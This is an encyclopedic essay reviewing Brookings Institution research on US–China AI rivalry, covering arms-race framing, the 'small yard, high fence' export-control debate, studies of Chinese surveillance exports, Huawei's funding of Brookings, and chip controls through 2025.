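# Brookings research on US–China AI competition and geopolitics

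## The Brookings initiative and its first case against an AI arms race, 2018–2019

Since 2018, scholars at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., have published reports, testimony and commentary on the role of artificial intelligence in the rivalry between the United States and China. They have debated whether the rivalry is an arms race, whether China exports repression, whether American chip controls work, and whether the two governments should race or talk. Brookings itself takes no side, since each publication reflects only its authors' views.

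The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative connects this work. According to Brookings (2025), it was founded in 2018 to promote the good governance of new technologies. The initiative does its own research and links research centers across the institution. Brookings lists seven: the Center for Technology Innovation, the Center for Universal Education, the Center for Sustainable Development, the Africa Growth Initiative, the Center for Regulation and Markets, the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, and the John L. Thornton China Center. Much of the writing on China and AI came from Brookings' Foreign Policy research program, which includes the Talbott and Thornton centers.

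Some of the initiative's early leaders also came from Foreign Policy. Chris Meserole, a fellow there with interests in AI, international security and authoritarian regimes, became deputy director in 2019, according to his curriculum vitae, Meserole (2020). The next version, Meserole (2021), lists him as director of research and policy, and he later headed the initiative. He left to run the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had launched. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) reported his appointment on October 25, 2023. Jessica Brandt, at one time the initiative's policy director, was also a fellow in the Talbott Center, according to her staff profile, Brookings' *Jessica Brandt*.

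The current director, Elham Tabassi, is an engineer who came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, where she was lead author of its AI Risk Management Framework. Brookings announced her appointment on January 30, 2025, with a start date of March 10, and made her a senior fellow in the Global Economy and Development program.

### Global China and the Thornton China Center

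The largest set of Brookings papers on Chinese technology came from Global China, a project of its Foreign Policy program on China's growing role in the world. Bruce Jones, then the program's director, described the project at an event on October 1, 2019, transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2019). It aimed to produce a baseline assessment of China's activities abroad by region and issue, with "frontier technologies" as one of several research areas. The Ford Foundation funded the project, which was planned to last two years. Its authors were often writing for colleagues in government. Jones told the audience that some Brookings scholars were on leave in the Trump administration, while others were advising several Democratic presidential campaigns, including Joe Biden's.

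The project's technology papers followed in 2020. Brookings' *Global China* lists a dozen, plus an overview, on topics including 5G networks, digital payments, biotechnology and space. Three bear closely on AI: Elsa Kania's on autonomous weapons, Sheena Chestnut Greitens's on surveillance exports, and Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn's on advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra, Rush Doshi, Ryan Hass and Emilie Kimball edited the series and turned the project into a book, *Global China* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues, 2021). Hass was also a fellow at the Thornton China Center, where he had co-written a paper on AI before the project's technology papers appeared.

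Four terms recur in that paper and the later ones:

- An export control is a government rule that bars the sale of a product or technology abroad, or requires a license for it.
- A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and push it to respond in kind.
- Track II dialogue means talks between unofficial experts from two countries, held alongside official talks or in place of them.
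- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. It matters in the later debate, but Hass and his co-author did not discuss it.

### The 2019 paper

Hass and Balin argue against an arms race in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, which China Daily dates to early January 2019. Zach Balin was a senior research assistant and project manager at the Thornton China Center. The paper is part of *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, a Brookings series from 2018 and 2019 in which scholars from across the institution examined how AI would affect their fields.

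Hass and Balin begin with the March 2016 match in which a Google system beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, before an audience of more than 280 million, most of them Chinese. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which called for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major advances by 2025 and be a world leader in the field by 2030. Alarmed, the US government tightened its screening of foreign investment, looked harder at academic exchanges, imposed tariffs and prosecuted more cases of economic espionage. A Hoover Institution analysis found that early American steps toward a national AI strategy also seem to have heightened Beijing's fear of falling behind.

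By then officials and commentators were routinely comparing US–China competition in AI to the Cold War. Hass and Balin thought the comparison was more misleading than useful. They acknowledged the rivalry and defended the United States' right to protect its technology, but they objected to a zero-sum view, in which every Chinese advance counts as an American loss, because it removes any reason to coordinate on shared problems or learn from the other side. They also opposed "decoupling", the deliberate separation of the two economies. American and Chinese researchers were increasingly writing papers together, and investors from both countries were backing AI companies in both.

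Their main factual claim was that the two countries were moving further ahead of all others. They cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the United States and China would capture 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion that AI was expected to add to the world economy by 2030. Of roughly 4,500 companies working with AI, about half operated in the United States and a third in China. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecast of who gains from AI partly measures how large the economies already are, and a count of companies gives a small start-up the same weight as Google. They show that the two countries were ahead in 2018. For the stronger claim that others could not catch up, the paper relies on a list of advantages (research expertise, capital, data, supportive policy, competitive markets) that "no other country soon will replicate".

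Hass and Balin then sorted the relationship into four domains, of which the military one worried them most. The two countries were already in a security dilemma, and autonomous weapons could worsen it by leading each side to nationalize its research and hide it. In a confrontation in the South China Sea, for example, machines might escalate faster than people could intervene. They wanted both governments to start setting limits on the use of AI in war, and thought the negotiation of earlier treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention could offer lessons.

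In trade, they saw a danger that the world would split into two technological spheres, with 5G as the early sign. Both countries would lose, because Chinese firms would be left mainly with poorer markets and American firms would crowd into rich ones. In politics, they feared that AI would make election interference more persuasive and more personal, though they noted that no public evidence showed China doing this to the United States. They also raised the concern that China would export its surveillance methods "more by default than design", which later Brookings studies examined with data. Since reports suggested that China was breaking a 2015 agreement against commercial cyber-espionage, they proposed that talks on political interference start at the Track II level and move into official channels over time.

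They saw the most room for cooperation in the social domain. Both countries would face job losses early, though the estimates they quote left the scale very uncertain. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put 10 percent of American jobs at high risk, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee thought that automating 40 to 50 percent would be technically possible within ten to twenty years. Both countries also had aging populations and rising health costs, so both could gain from sharing work on medical imaging and diagnosis. Weather modeling and energy use were other areas where sharing work could help both.

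Hass and Balin make four recommendations. They ask the leaders of both countries to state jointly that they will manage competition over AI and encourage cooperation where both benefit. They ask Americans to keep a sense of proportion, because China's plan to dominate AI was "more ambition than achievement to date". They want the United States to invest in its own strengths in education, immigration and capital. They also want it to work with allies, partly to harmonize export controls and investment reviews and so limit the transfer to China of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

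### Whether a fence fits the argument

That last request fits awkwardly with the paper's argument against zero-sum thinking. So does the authors' approval of a "small yard, high fence", meaning that a government should protect few technologies, but aggressively. They credit the phrase to Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, as Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks had done in an October 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Majalla reprinted as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*.

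Gates's prepared remarks do not contain those words. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, delivered on April 20, 2010, he called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, from the same day, gives the goal as "high walls around a smaller yard". A later Fox Business story, *Obama Fleshes Out Plan to Revamp Export Controls*, credited a version of that wording to Gates, and the shorter slogan looks like a paraphrase.

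Gates wanted to shorten the list of export controls inherited from the Cold War. He recalled that in 1982, when he was tracking illegal technology transfers for the CIA, the list was so long that his staff wasted time on goods anyone could buy at Radio Shack. In 2010 the government was still reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries, and approving well over 95 percent of them. Gates also argued that controls work far better when several partners with shared interests apply them.

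On that reasoning, the two halves of the Hass and Balin paper are consistent. A country can deny a rival a few military technologies and still trade, publish and negotiate with it on everything else, and allies are more likely to enforce a short list than a long one. Experience with CoCom, the Cold War body that the United States and its partners used to withhold technology from the Soviet bloc, supports this. The first lesson in *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), a Texas National Security Review discussion with the political scientist Jennifer Lind, is that the regime's growth weakened enforcement and encouraged defection.

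But this approach depends on keeping the yard of protected technologies small, and Hass and Balin ask only for "policy precision", without offering a test for what belongs in it. Laskai and Sacks went somewhat further, proposing to protect what matters most to national security and to look hardest at areas where China is furthest behind and so most tempted to steal. Even so, they passed on a warning from the researcher Martin Chorzempa that a loose legal definition of advanced technology could include the algorithms Netflix uses to recommend films. AI is especially hard to classify because hospitals and armies use the same chips and methods.

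Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, brought the "small yard, high fence" slogan to Brookings in April 2023, six months after new American controls on advanced chips had taken effect. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he described narrow restrictions on the most advanced semiconductor technology, said that key allies had followed suit, and denied that the restrictions amounted to a "technology blockade". Sullivan was defending new controls, whereas Gates had used the image to argue for fewer. Twenty months later, Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security argued in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) that the strategy's two goals conflicted, because it sought a fundamental shift in technology competition without upsetting the global economic order. Triolo contends in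 *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard has widened to include large parts of the chip industry. Others thought it was too small from the start, including Oren Cass of the conservative group American Compass, who called decoupling "essential" in one of the responses to Sullivan's speech that Brookings collected.

Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023) that the policy seemed designed to curb China's technological progress. His view reflects the security dilemma that Hass and Balin describe for weapons but never apply to export controls. Their position is coherent as a plan, but it requires restraint in Washington and some belief in that restraint in Beijing, and both proved hard to achieve.

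### How the forecasts have held up

The American and Chinese technology sectors have moved apart since 2019, but not along the regional lines Hass and Balin suggested. They thought Europe, the Americas and Australia might largely adopt American technology, while Asia, Africa and the Middle East adopted Chinese technology. The Gulf states are the clearest exception. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended exporting advanced American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as a way to win the AI race, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Meanwhile, Chinese AI models have spread widely enough that an essay in Just Security treats their distribution as a geopolitical problem. A country can run Chinese models on American chips, so assigning whole continents to one supplier was probably too coarse.

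The claim that no third country would catch up has held up better, at least for the most capable AI models. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025) names four companies that lead on almost every general measure, all of them American. The essay in Just Security lists Seoul, Taipei, Bangalore and Munich among the places where innovation now starts, but it is referring to technology in general. The claim's main weakness is hardware. Sullivan put the American share of world chip production at only about 10 percent, with the most advanced production concentrated elsewhere. The paper's own request for allied export controls makes little sense unless third countries hold technology that China needs. Khan and Flynn started from that premise in the chip paper they wrote for Global China a year later.

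The warning against panic was sound on the narrow point of general AI capability, where American companies still led in late 2025. But "more ambition than achievement" no longer describes Chinese technology as a whole. Foreign Affairs' *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026) puts China far ahead in making and deploying electric vehicles, batteries, wireless equipment and humanoid robots.

In December 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) made much the same case as Hass and Balin for a mix of competition and cooperation, and the US and Chinese governments later held talks on AI. But the change of language that Hass and Balin wanted did not come. In one of his first executive orders after returning to office in 2025, Donald Trump called for the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

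## Does China export AI-enabled repression? Studies from 2019 to 2023

Hass and Balin had worried that China would spread its surveillance methods without really planning to. In August 2019, two of their colleagues in the Foreign Policy program, Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole, described a more deliberate effort in a policy brief, *Exporting digital authoritarianism*. Polyakova directed a Brookings project on democracy and emerging technology, and Meserole helped lead the AIET Initiative. They argued that China and Russia had each developed a model of digital authoritarianism and begun to export it. They defined digital authoritarianism as the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to surveil, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad.

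The Chinese model is expensive and technical. The government took legal control of the internet in 1996, when only 150,000 people in China were online, and later built the Great Firewall, its censorship system. In 2005 it began a national camera network called SkyNet, and in 2015 it set a goal to cover all public spaces by 2020. A network of that size needs AI to recognize people and follow them from one camera to the next. The Chinese company SenseTime wanted to build a system that could do this on 100,000 video feeds at once. Polyakova and Meserole thought the 2020 goal far-fetched, and they described a national "social credit" score as more an aspiration than a reality.

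Russia's model is cheaper. It centers on SORM, a system the KGB first built to monitor phone calls. SORM now copies internet traffic to the security service, and the law requires internet providers to install it. Moscow also intimidates companies at home and spreads disinformation abroad. In April 2018 it tried to block the messaging app Telegram, but Telegram kept working. The attempt cut off at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupted banks and news sites. Even so, Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian model might spread further in the long run, because more governments could afford it.

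### From Xinjiang to foreign buyers

Polyakova and Meserole's main fear about China was that Beijing would sell illiberal governments the technologies it had developed in Xinjiang, the western region where it began a harsh security campaign in May 2014. Police there built checkpoints with iris scanners, collected DNA from Uyghurs, forced some people to install spyware on their phones and required a satellite navigation system in every vehicle. By 2019 the authorities were holding up to a million people.

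They saw that Chinese companies no longer made only cheap copies and that Beijing had started to treat technology exports as a source of strategic leverage, promoting them through its Belt and Road infrastructure program. Their examples include a Venezuelan identity card and database built with the Chinese company ZTE, and 4,300 cameras in Ecuador whose footage went to the intelligence services. At least 18 countries were using Chinese surveillance systems, and at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led trainings on "new media" or "information management".

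The evidence that surveillance systems went from Xinjiang to foreign buyers is weaker than the evidence that China used them in Xinjiang or that other countries bought Chinese technology. None of the cases follows a particular system from Xinjiang to another country. The Ethiopian case, in which security services used ZTE equipment to monitor activists and journalists, rests on a Human Rights Watch report from March 2014, two months before the Xinjiang campaign began. The count of 18 countries comes from Freedom House, a democracy watchdog. In an endnote, Polyakova and Meserole concede that it is "less straightforward" whether Beijing sees technology mainly as a means of strategic gain.

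They recommended tighter export controls on the advanced Western processors and sensors that Chinese surveillance systems still used. They also wanted the United States to designate regimes as "digital authoritarian" if they routinely used mass surveillance without adequate safeguards, and to impose heavy sanctions on the companies that supplied them, including Western ones. But they thought sanctions would not be enough unless democracies could offer a competing model of surveillance that protected civil liberties.

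### Push and pull

Eight months later, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens quoted their line about strategic leverage in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), a paper for the Global China project. She used it as an example of a supply-side or "push" explanation, in which Beijing drives the spread of the technology. She contrasted this with a "pull" explanation, in which foreign officials buy Chinese systems to solve their own problems, and then looked at which countries had bought them.

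Her team searched corporate, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. They counted only whole platforms for policing and public security, usually sold as "safe city" projects. A safe city platform combines cameras, databases and analysis software in a command center, so a city that had bought only Chinese cameras did not qualify. At least 80 countries had adopted such a platform since 2008, mostly in the last few years of that period.

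That was far more than others had found. Greitens cites counts of 18 countries from Freedom House, 43 from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and 52 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Huawei, the largest supplier, claimed more than 100 countries and regions but declined to give her a list. She reasoned that Huawei had an incentive to exaggerate and that the true figure lay somewhere in between.

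Greitens reached a larger number than the other researchers even though her definition was stricter, probably in part because she searched more broadly. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities* covers 73 agreements under Huawei's label, while Greitens included other Chinese suppliers and added up twelve years of adoptions.

Both explanations had some support. Countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt the platforms, as were countries with high crime rates. The level of democracy made little difference, with safe city projects appearing in France and Germany as well as in Laos and Saudi Arabia. Greitens offered the statistical analysis on request but did not print it, so the paper does not show how large the effects are.

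Her longest example is the Philippines, where Huawei already had one safe city project in a district of Manila. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the two governments signed an agreement for a system of 12,000 cameras and a command center linking the police, the emergency line, and the fire and prison services. The system was meant to cut crime by 15 percent and improve response time by 25 percent. It was to cost 20.31 billion pesos, close to $400 million, and a Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion of that, or about 94 percent.

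Philippine senators objected that a 2017 Chinese law could require Huawei to hand over data. The interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage the project and all its data. The deal involved both a local wish to reduce crime and a Chinese loan that made the purchase possible, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

The "pull" was not necessarily benign either, since a government can want a system both for crime control and for harsher ends. PBS NewsHour's *Is this Chinese technology a Trojan horse for spreading authoritarianism* connects the purchase to President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Its producers heard praise for such systems from police and alarm from human rights advocates.

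Greitens observed that the first decision to buy the technology often falls to a mayor, governor or police chief, who may care about crime, tourism and the next election and know little about national security. American warnings about China tend to have little effect on these officials, so she wanted Washington to tailor its message to each country and offer alternatives. She thought the United States should also be able to use export controls and sanctions.

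### The trade in facial recognition

The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) built the next large dataset for *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a working paper of Brookings' Center on Regulation and Markets. It covers cross-border sales of facial recognition technology from 2008 to 2021. They began with the 1,300 sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, which yielded 313 confirmed deals. They then searched company websites and news reports for deals involving the firms in that report and 2,878 facial recognition companies listed in a financial database. Software picked out likely deals and people checked them. In total, they found 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

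China was the largest exporter, though the size of its lead is unclear. Beraja and colleagues report 201 Chinese deals and 128 American ones in their introduction, but 238 and 211 in their main analysis, which covers the 100 largest economies. China also sold to more countries than the United States did, 83 compared with 48.

To test whether China has a special advantage in facial recognition, they compared it with other "frontier" technologies such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one sold any of a given technology to the other, adjusting for distance and the size of both economies. Exporters other than China were about 36 percentage points less likely to sell facial recognition than another frontier technology, while China was about 12 points more likely. They estimate China's advantage as the difference, 47 points.

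This comparison is weak in one respect, because figures for the other technologies come from official trade statistics, in broad categories that include steam turbines, while the AI deals come from announcements and press reports. Trade statistics include shipments that nobody publicized, but the AI records miss such deals. Beraja and colleagues tried to limit the problem by measuring only whether two countries traded at all, and they got similar results when they counted deals.

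They also suggest that the advantage came from police contracts in China. In earlier work on Chinese AI companies, they had found that firms with these contracts gained access to government data, such as video from street cameras, and became more likely to export. This supports part of Polyakova and Meserole's argument, since it ties foreign sales to surveillance at home, though not to Xinjiang in particular.

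Beraja and colleagues then grouped countries by Polity score, a standard rating of political systems, and classed those below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. These countries accounted for 45 percent of China's deals and 23 percent of America's. Relative to their purchases of other Chinese technology, they were more likely than strong democracies to buy Chinese facial recognition. No other Chinese frontier technology showed this pattern, and neither did American facial recognition on the same test.

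Among autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was also associated with an increase of nearly 10 percentage points in the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. The researchers found no such increase in the years before or after, in purchases from the United States, or among strong democracies.

I would be cautious about that result if it stood alone, because it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance and yearly data cannot show whether the unrest or the deal came first.

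### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Greitens found that a country's level of democracy hardly predicted adoption, while Beraja and colleagues found a clear tilt toward less democratic countries. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

| | Greitens | Beraja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A Chinese platform for policing or public security | A facial recognition deal with a public or private buyer |
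| Period | 2008–2019 | 2008–2021 |
| Measure of politics | Level of democracy or freedom | Polity score above or below a cutoff of 7 |
| Comparison | Countries that adopted against those that did not | Other exporters and other technologies |

The averages in the 2023 paper show how both findings can be true. Strong democracies averaged 1.9 facial recognition deals with Chinese companies, and other countries averaged 2.3. Those counts alone show little political pattern, which is roughly what Greitens saw. But strong democracies bought much more facial recognition overall, averaging 20.9 deals against 9.4 elsewhere, so Chinese companies supplied about 9 percent of the deals in strong democracies and about 24 percent in the rest.

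Different units of counting probably explain some of the remaining gap. A national police platform and a small commercial sale can each count as one deal in the 2023 data. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) reports that Megvii, a Chinese AI company, supplied face verification to a gym in Thailand. A sale like that has little to do with state repression.

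The dispute over whether supply or demand drives these exports is harder to settle. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidizes sales to autocracies. Their finding on unrest points to political demand from governments that may fear protesters as much as criminals. But in the Philippines, a loan from a Chinese state bank covered nearly the whole price. The evidence fits a market in which buyers have their own reasons and Beijing supports the sales it cares about.

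### Whether the technology causes repression

None of these studies shows that Chinese technology makes a government more repressive. Greitens called rigorous evidence on the platforms' effects outside China "thin to nonexistent". She also noted that a system could both reduce crime and help a government pursue its opponents. Beraja and colleagues warned that exports may strengthen autocrats, but they inferred this from data on who buys the technology. A government that buys facial recognition during protests might well have cracked down without it.

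Evidence that the platforms reduce crime is also weak. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its systems covered. CSIS compared this with police figures, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation.

Two cases from Peterson and Hoffman suggest that how governments use exported surveillance technology depends heavily on local law. In 2017 Huawei gave 240 facial recognition cameras to the French city of Valenciennes, which does not use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Myanmar's capital has 335 Huawei cameras, and the country's military junta has removed protections against warrantless surveillance.

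Peterson and Hoffman also pointed to Western suppliers. Libya's security services spied on journalists with French technology, Bahrain's probably used German technology against activists, and Chinese surveillance companies relied on American chips. They still considered Chinese exports riskier, because companies often design them for coercion. They also worried that Chinese companies were the only ones proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body. Their first recommendation was that democracies prove they can use such tools responsibly at home, for example by requiring police to get a warrant before a facial recognition search.

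A convincing test of harm would compare repression before and after installation, in places that bought a system and in similar places that did not. It would need newer data, since the two main datasets end in 2019 and 2021. For now, the case for restricting sales rests on documented abuses in particular countries and a reasonable fear that more will follow.

### Huawei's support for Brookings

Before any of this work, Brookings had published a much more favorable account of safe cities, partly funded by Huawei. West and Bernstein (2017), in *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation*, rated 17 cities on their use of technology for public safety and recommended integrated command centers, a product Huawei sells. The report came from the Center for Technology Innovation and disclosed Huawei's support near the front. It was launched at a Huawei event in Kuala Lumpur, according to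 Huawei's *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017).

The ratings have a problem even with the disclosure. West and Bernstein gave cities credit for adopting video surveillance, predictive analytics and similar tools, so a city could raise its score by buying what the sponsor sold. They also counted crime rates and listed privacy among the difficulties, but they treated privacy mainly as something for cities to balance against safety.

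By January 2019, Brookings was under public scrutiny for six-figure donations from Huawei, as The Japan Times' *World's think tank dilemma* (2019) reported. The journalist Isaac Stone Fish had criticized Brookings in The Washington Post for praising Huawei technology that Chinese security forces used. Lo's South China Morning Post column, *US hack leads the charge against China*, gives a hostile summary of his article. Lo replied that the technology was a set of cameras watching a river popular with tourists, meant to prevent drownings and illegal dumping.

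In the report, Brookings responded to concern about donor influence with a general statement of its commitment to independence. Its current *Research independence and integrity policies* bar staff from promoting a donor's interests and give scholars the final word on their research. Brookings also says that it takes no money from the Chinese government, but that does not settle whether it accepts money from Huawei, which is a company.

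## Chip export controls, from the 2020 proposal to the licenses of 2026

Polyakova and Meserole had wanted tighter controls on the Western processors inside Chinese surveillance systems. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed controls on the machines that make processors. Both were research fellows at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which partnered with Brookings on the paper for the Global China series.

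### Machines before chips

A chip's speed and running costs depend largely on the size of its transistors, the tiny switches that perform calculations. Smaller transistors make a chip faster and cheaper to run, but each reduction in size makes the factory more expensive. By 2020 a factory for the most advanced chips cost more than $10 billion, and most companies had stopped trying to make them. In 2019, 94 chipmakers could produce, or planned to produce, transistors of 180 nanometers or smaller, the standard of 1999. Only three had reached 5 nanometers or planned to: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. China's top chipmaker, SMIC, had just begun making small numbers of 14-nanometer chips, about five years behind the leaders.

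To catch up, China's government planned to put $150 billion into the industry over ten years. From 2014 to 2018, SMIC received subsidies worth more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 percent at the three leaders. But SMIC's factories ran on foreign machines. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2 percent. Supply was most concentrated in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to mass-produce the newest chips.

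Khan and Flynn therefore wanted the three governments to stop exports to China of lithography machines that could make transistors of 45 nanometers or smaller, along with other equipment that few countries supply. They wanted democracies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, but not to its military or surveillance agencies. Chinese companies have less reason to buy from SMIC when they can buy good foreign chips, so a chip ban would send SMIC new customers. In an endnote, they warned that controls on chips "may be inadvisable" until the equipment controls had cut China's capacity.

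### What their estimate assumes

They estimated that equipment controls could reduce Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, measured by silicon wafers processed per month. Measured by the number of transistors on those wafers, which adjusts for quality, their share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

Khan and Flynn made the calculation mostly by removing China's capacity at 45 nanometers and below from a May 2019 industry database. The database did not show how much of each type of chip each factory made, so they assumed that every factory made only the smallest transistors it supported, including sizes that companies had only planned.

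The estimate also assumes that China could not keep its old machines running once foreign companies stopped repairing them. The example given is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that the United States put under strict controls in 2018. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff, and the company's new $6 billion factory halted operations. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing its equipment, so it was probably easier to stop than SMIC, which had engineers with years of experience on working production lines.

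The controls would also work only if China failed to build replacement machines. Khan and Flynn noted that by 2017 its national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials, compared with $8.3 billion on factories. The low spending suggests that the Chinese equipment industry was weak, but it also shows that Beijing had barely tried to build it up, and a ban would give it a strong reason to try harder. Khan and Flynn argued that money could not easily buy the know-how, especially since controls would also stop American, Japanese and Dutch experts from helping.

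Foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung also owned factories in China. If governments exempted those factories, the quality-adjusted share of capacity located in China would fall only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent. The headline figure of 0.2 percent covers only Chinese companies.

### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The rules covered the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run large AI models, and they barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. A year later the government added more equipment and extended the equipment licensing rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries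 Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

This policy differed from the one Khan and Flynn had proposed, which was to control machines first and keep selling chips. The government restricted both at once. For processors, its equipment rules focused on factories working at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, which left China far more room than a 45-nanometer limit would have. The United States also acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join, and both added their own equipment controls in 2023.

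Several people behind the Global China series had joined the administration. Two of the series' editors worked at the National Security Council, Tarun Chhabra as senior director for technology and national security and Rush Doshi on China policy. Khan was a director there in the same field as Chhabra, whom he and Flynn had thanked in their paper for comments and discussion.

These links make it likely that officials knew the paper's argument, but they do not show that it shaped the rules. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to block an EUV sale to China before the paper came out, and Khan and Flynn praised the result. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), said that "the real cause" of the 2022 controls was the council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress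 in AI. Chhabra and Khan may have influenced that conclusion, but it is a reason to restrict chips, and the paper had advised against restricting them so early. Showing that the paper shaped the rules would require drafts of the rules or testimony from the people who wrote them.

### A strategy beyond controls

A month before the controls, five scholars published a broader plan through Brookings' Foreign Policy program. Brandt, Kreps and colleagues (2022), in *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*, included Meserole, Pavneet Singh and Melanie Sisson. They divided the competition into four areas:

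- **Talent.** The government should collect better data on technical workers, invest in vocational training and study whether the country issues enough H-1B visas for skilled workers.
- **Norms and standards.** The State Department should build up its capacity to take part in international AI standards bodies. American experts should also hold more frequent safety talks with Chinese counterparts.
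- **Research and development.** Public money should go to AI that protects privacy, to AI safety, and to alternatives to conventional chips, such as processors that compute with light.
- **Trade, investment and industrial policy.** The United States should spread chip production across more countries and keep a three-month reserve of chips.

They thought export controls "tailored to advanced military technologies" were sensible. But they warned that a purely defensive policy would reduce American companies' growth and provoke retaliation, and that tariffs and sanctions would raise consumer prices.

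The mix of defense and investment had a precedent. In *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, Branstetter (2024) recalls that when Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones in the 1980s, the Reagan administration limited Japanese chip exports to the United States and helped fund SEMATECH, an American manufacturing consortium. The administration was protecting the American market rather than trying to keep a rival from making chips.

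Brandt and colleagues offered 19 proposals without ranking them or estimating their costs, so it is hard to tell which they would give up first. They also did not ask whether controls on chipmaking equipment could work, a question that became central within weeks.

### Chinese chipmaking since 2020

Khan and Flynn predicted that the Dutch ban on EUV machines would keep Chinese factories from getting past 7 nanometers "for the foreseeable future". In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made without EUV. SMIC used immersion lithography, an older method that shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. To make such small features with this method, a factory must print some layers in several passes, which raises costs and causes more defects.

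The phone surprised many people in Washington, but it is fairly consistent with the 2020 paper. Khan and Flynn listed immersion lithography as suitable for transistors from 45 down to 7 nanometers. They also noted that existing rules did not cover the more advanced immersion machines, and urged governments to close this "loophole". But in 2023, ASML sold more of its slightly dated lithography tools to Chinese customers. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) uses those sales as evidence that controls backfire, but the sales are at least as good evidence that the controls left out machines China needed.

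SMIC has since moved somewhat beyond 7 nanometers with the same kind of equipment. The processor in a Huawei phone from late 2025 has denser circuits than SMIC's 7-nanometer chips, but they are less dense than those in TSMC's 5-nanometer chips, which entered mass production in 2020. Chinese factories have therefore advanced further with this equipment than Khan and Flynn expected, but they are still years behind.

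Their main estimate remains untested, because no government imposed the full ban it describes. ASML still expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

AI development depends on the number of chips as well as their quality. The Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model with Huawei's Ascend chips, which shows that domestic hardware can support a capable model, but not that Huawei can supply the rest of the country. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing argued that leading AI work needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and that China is not very good at making them.

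### Do bans build up Huawei?

Later Brookings commentaries argued for selling China more chips. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* appeared in August 2025, after a dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the Biden administration's limits. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors, and the Commerce Department responded by restricting the H20. Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company announced that the government would grant licenses for the chip after all.

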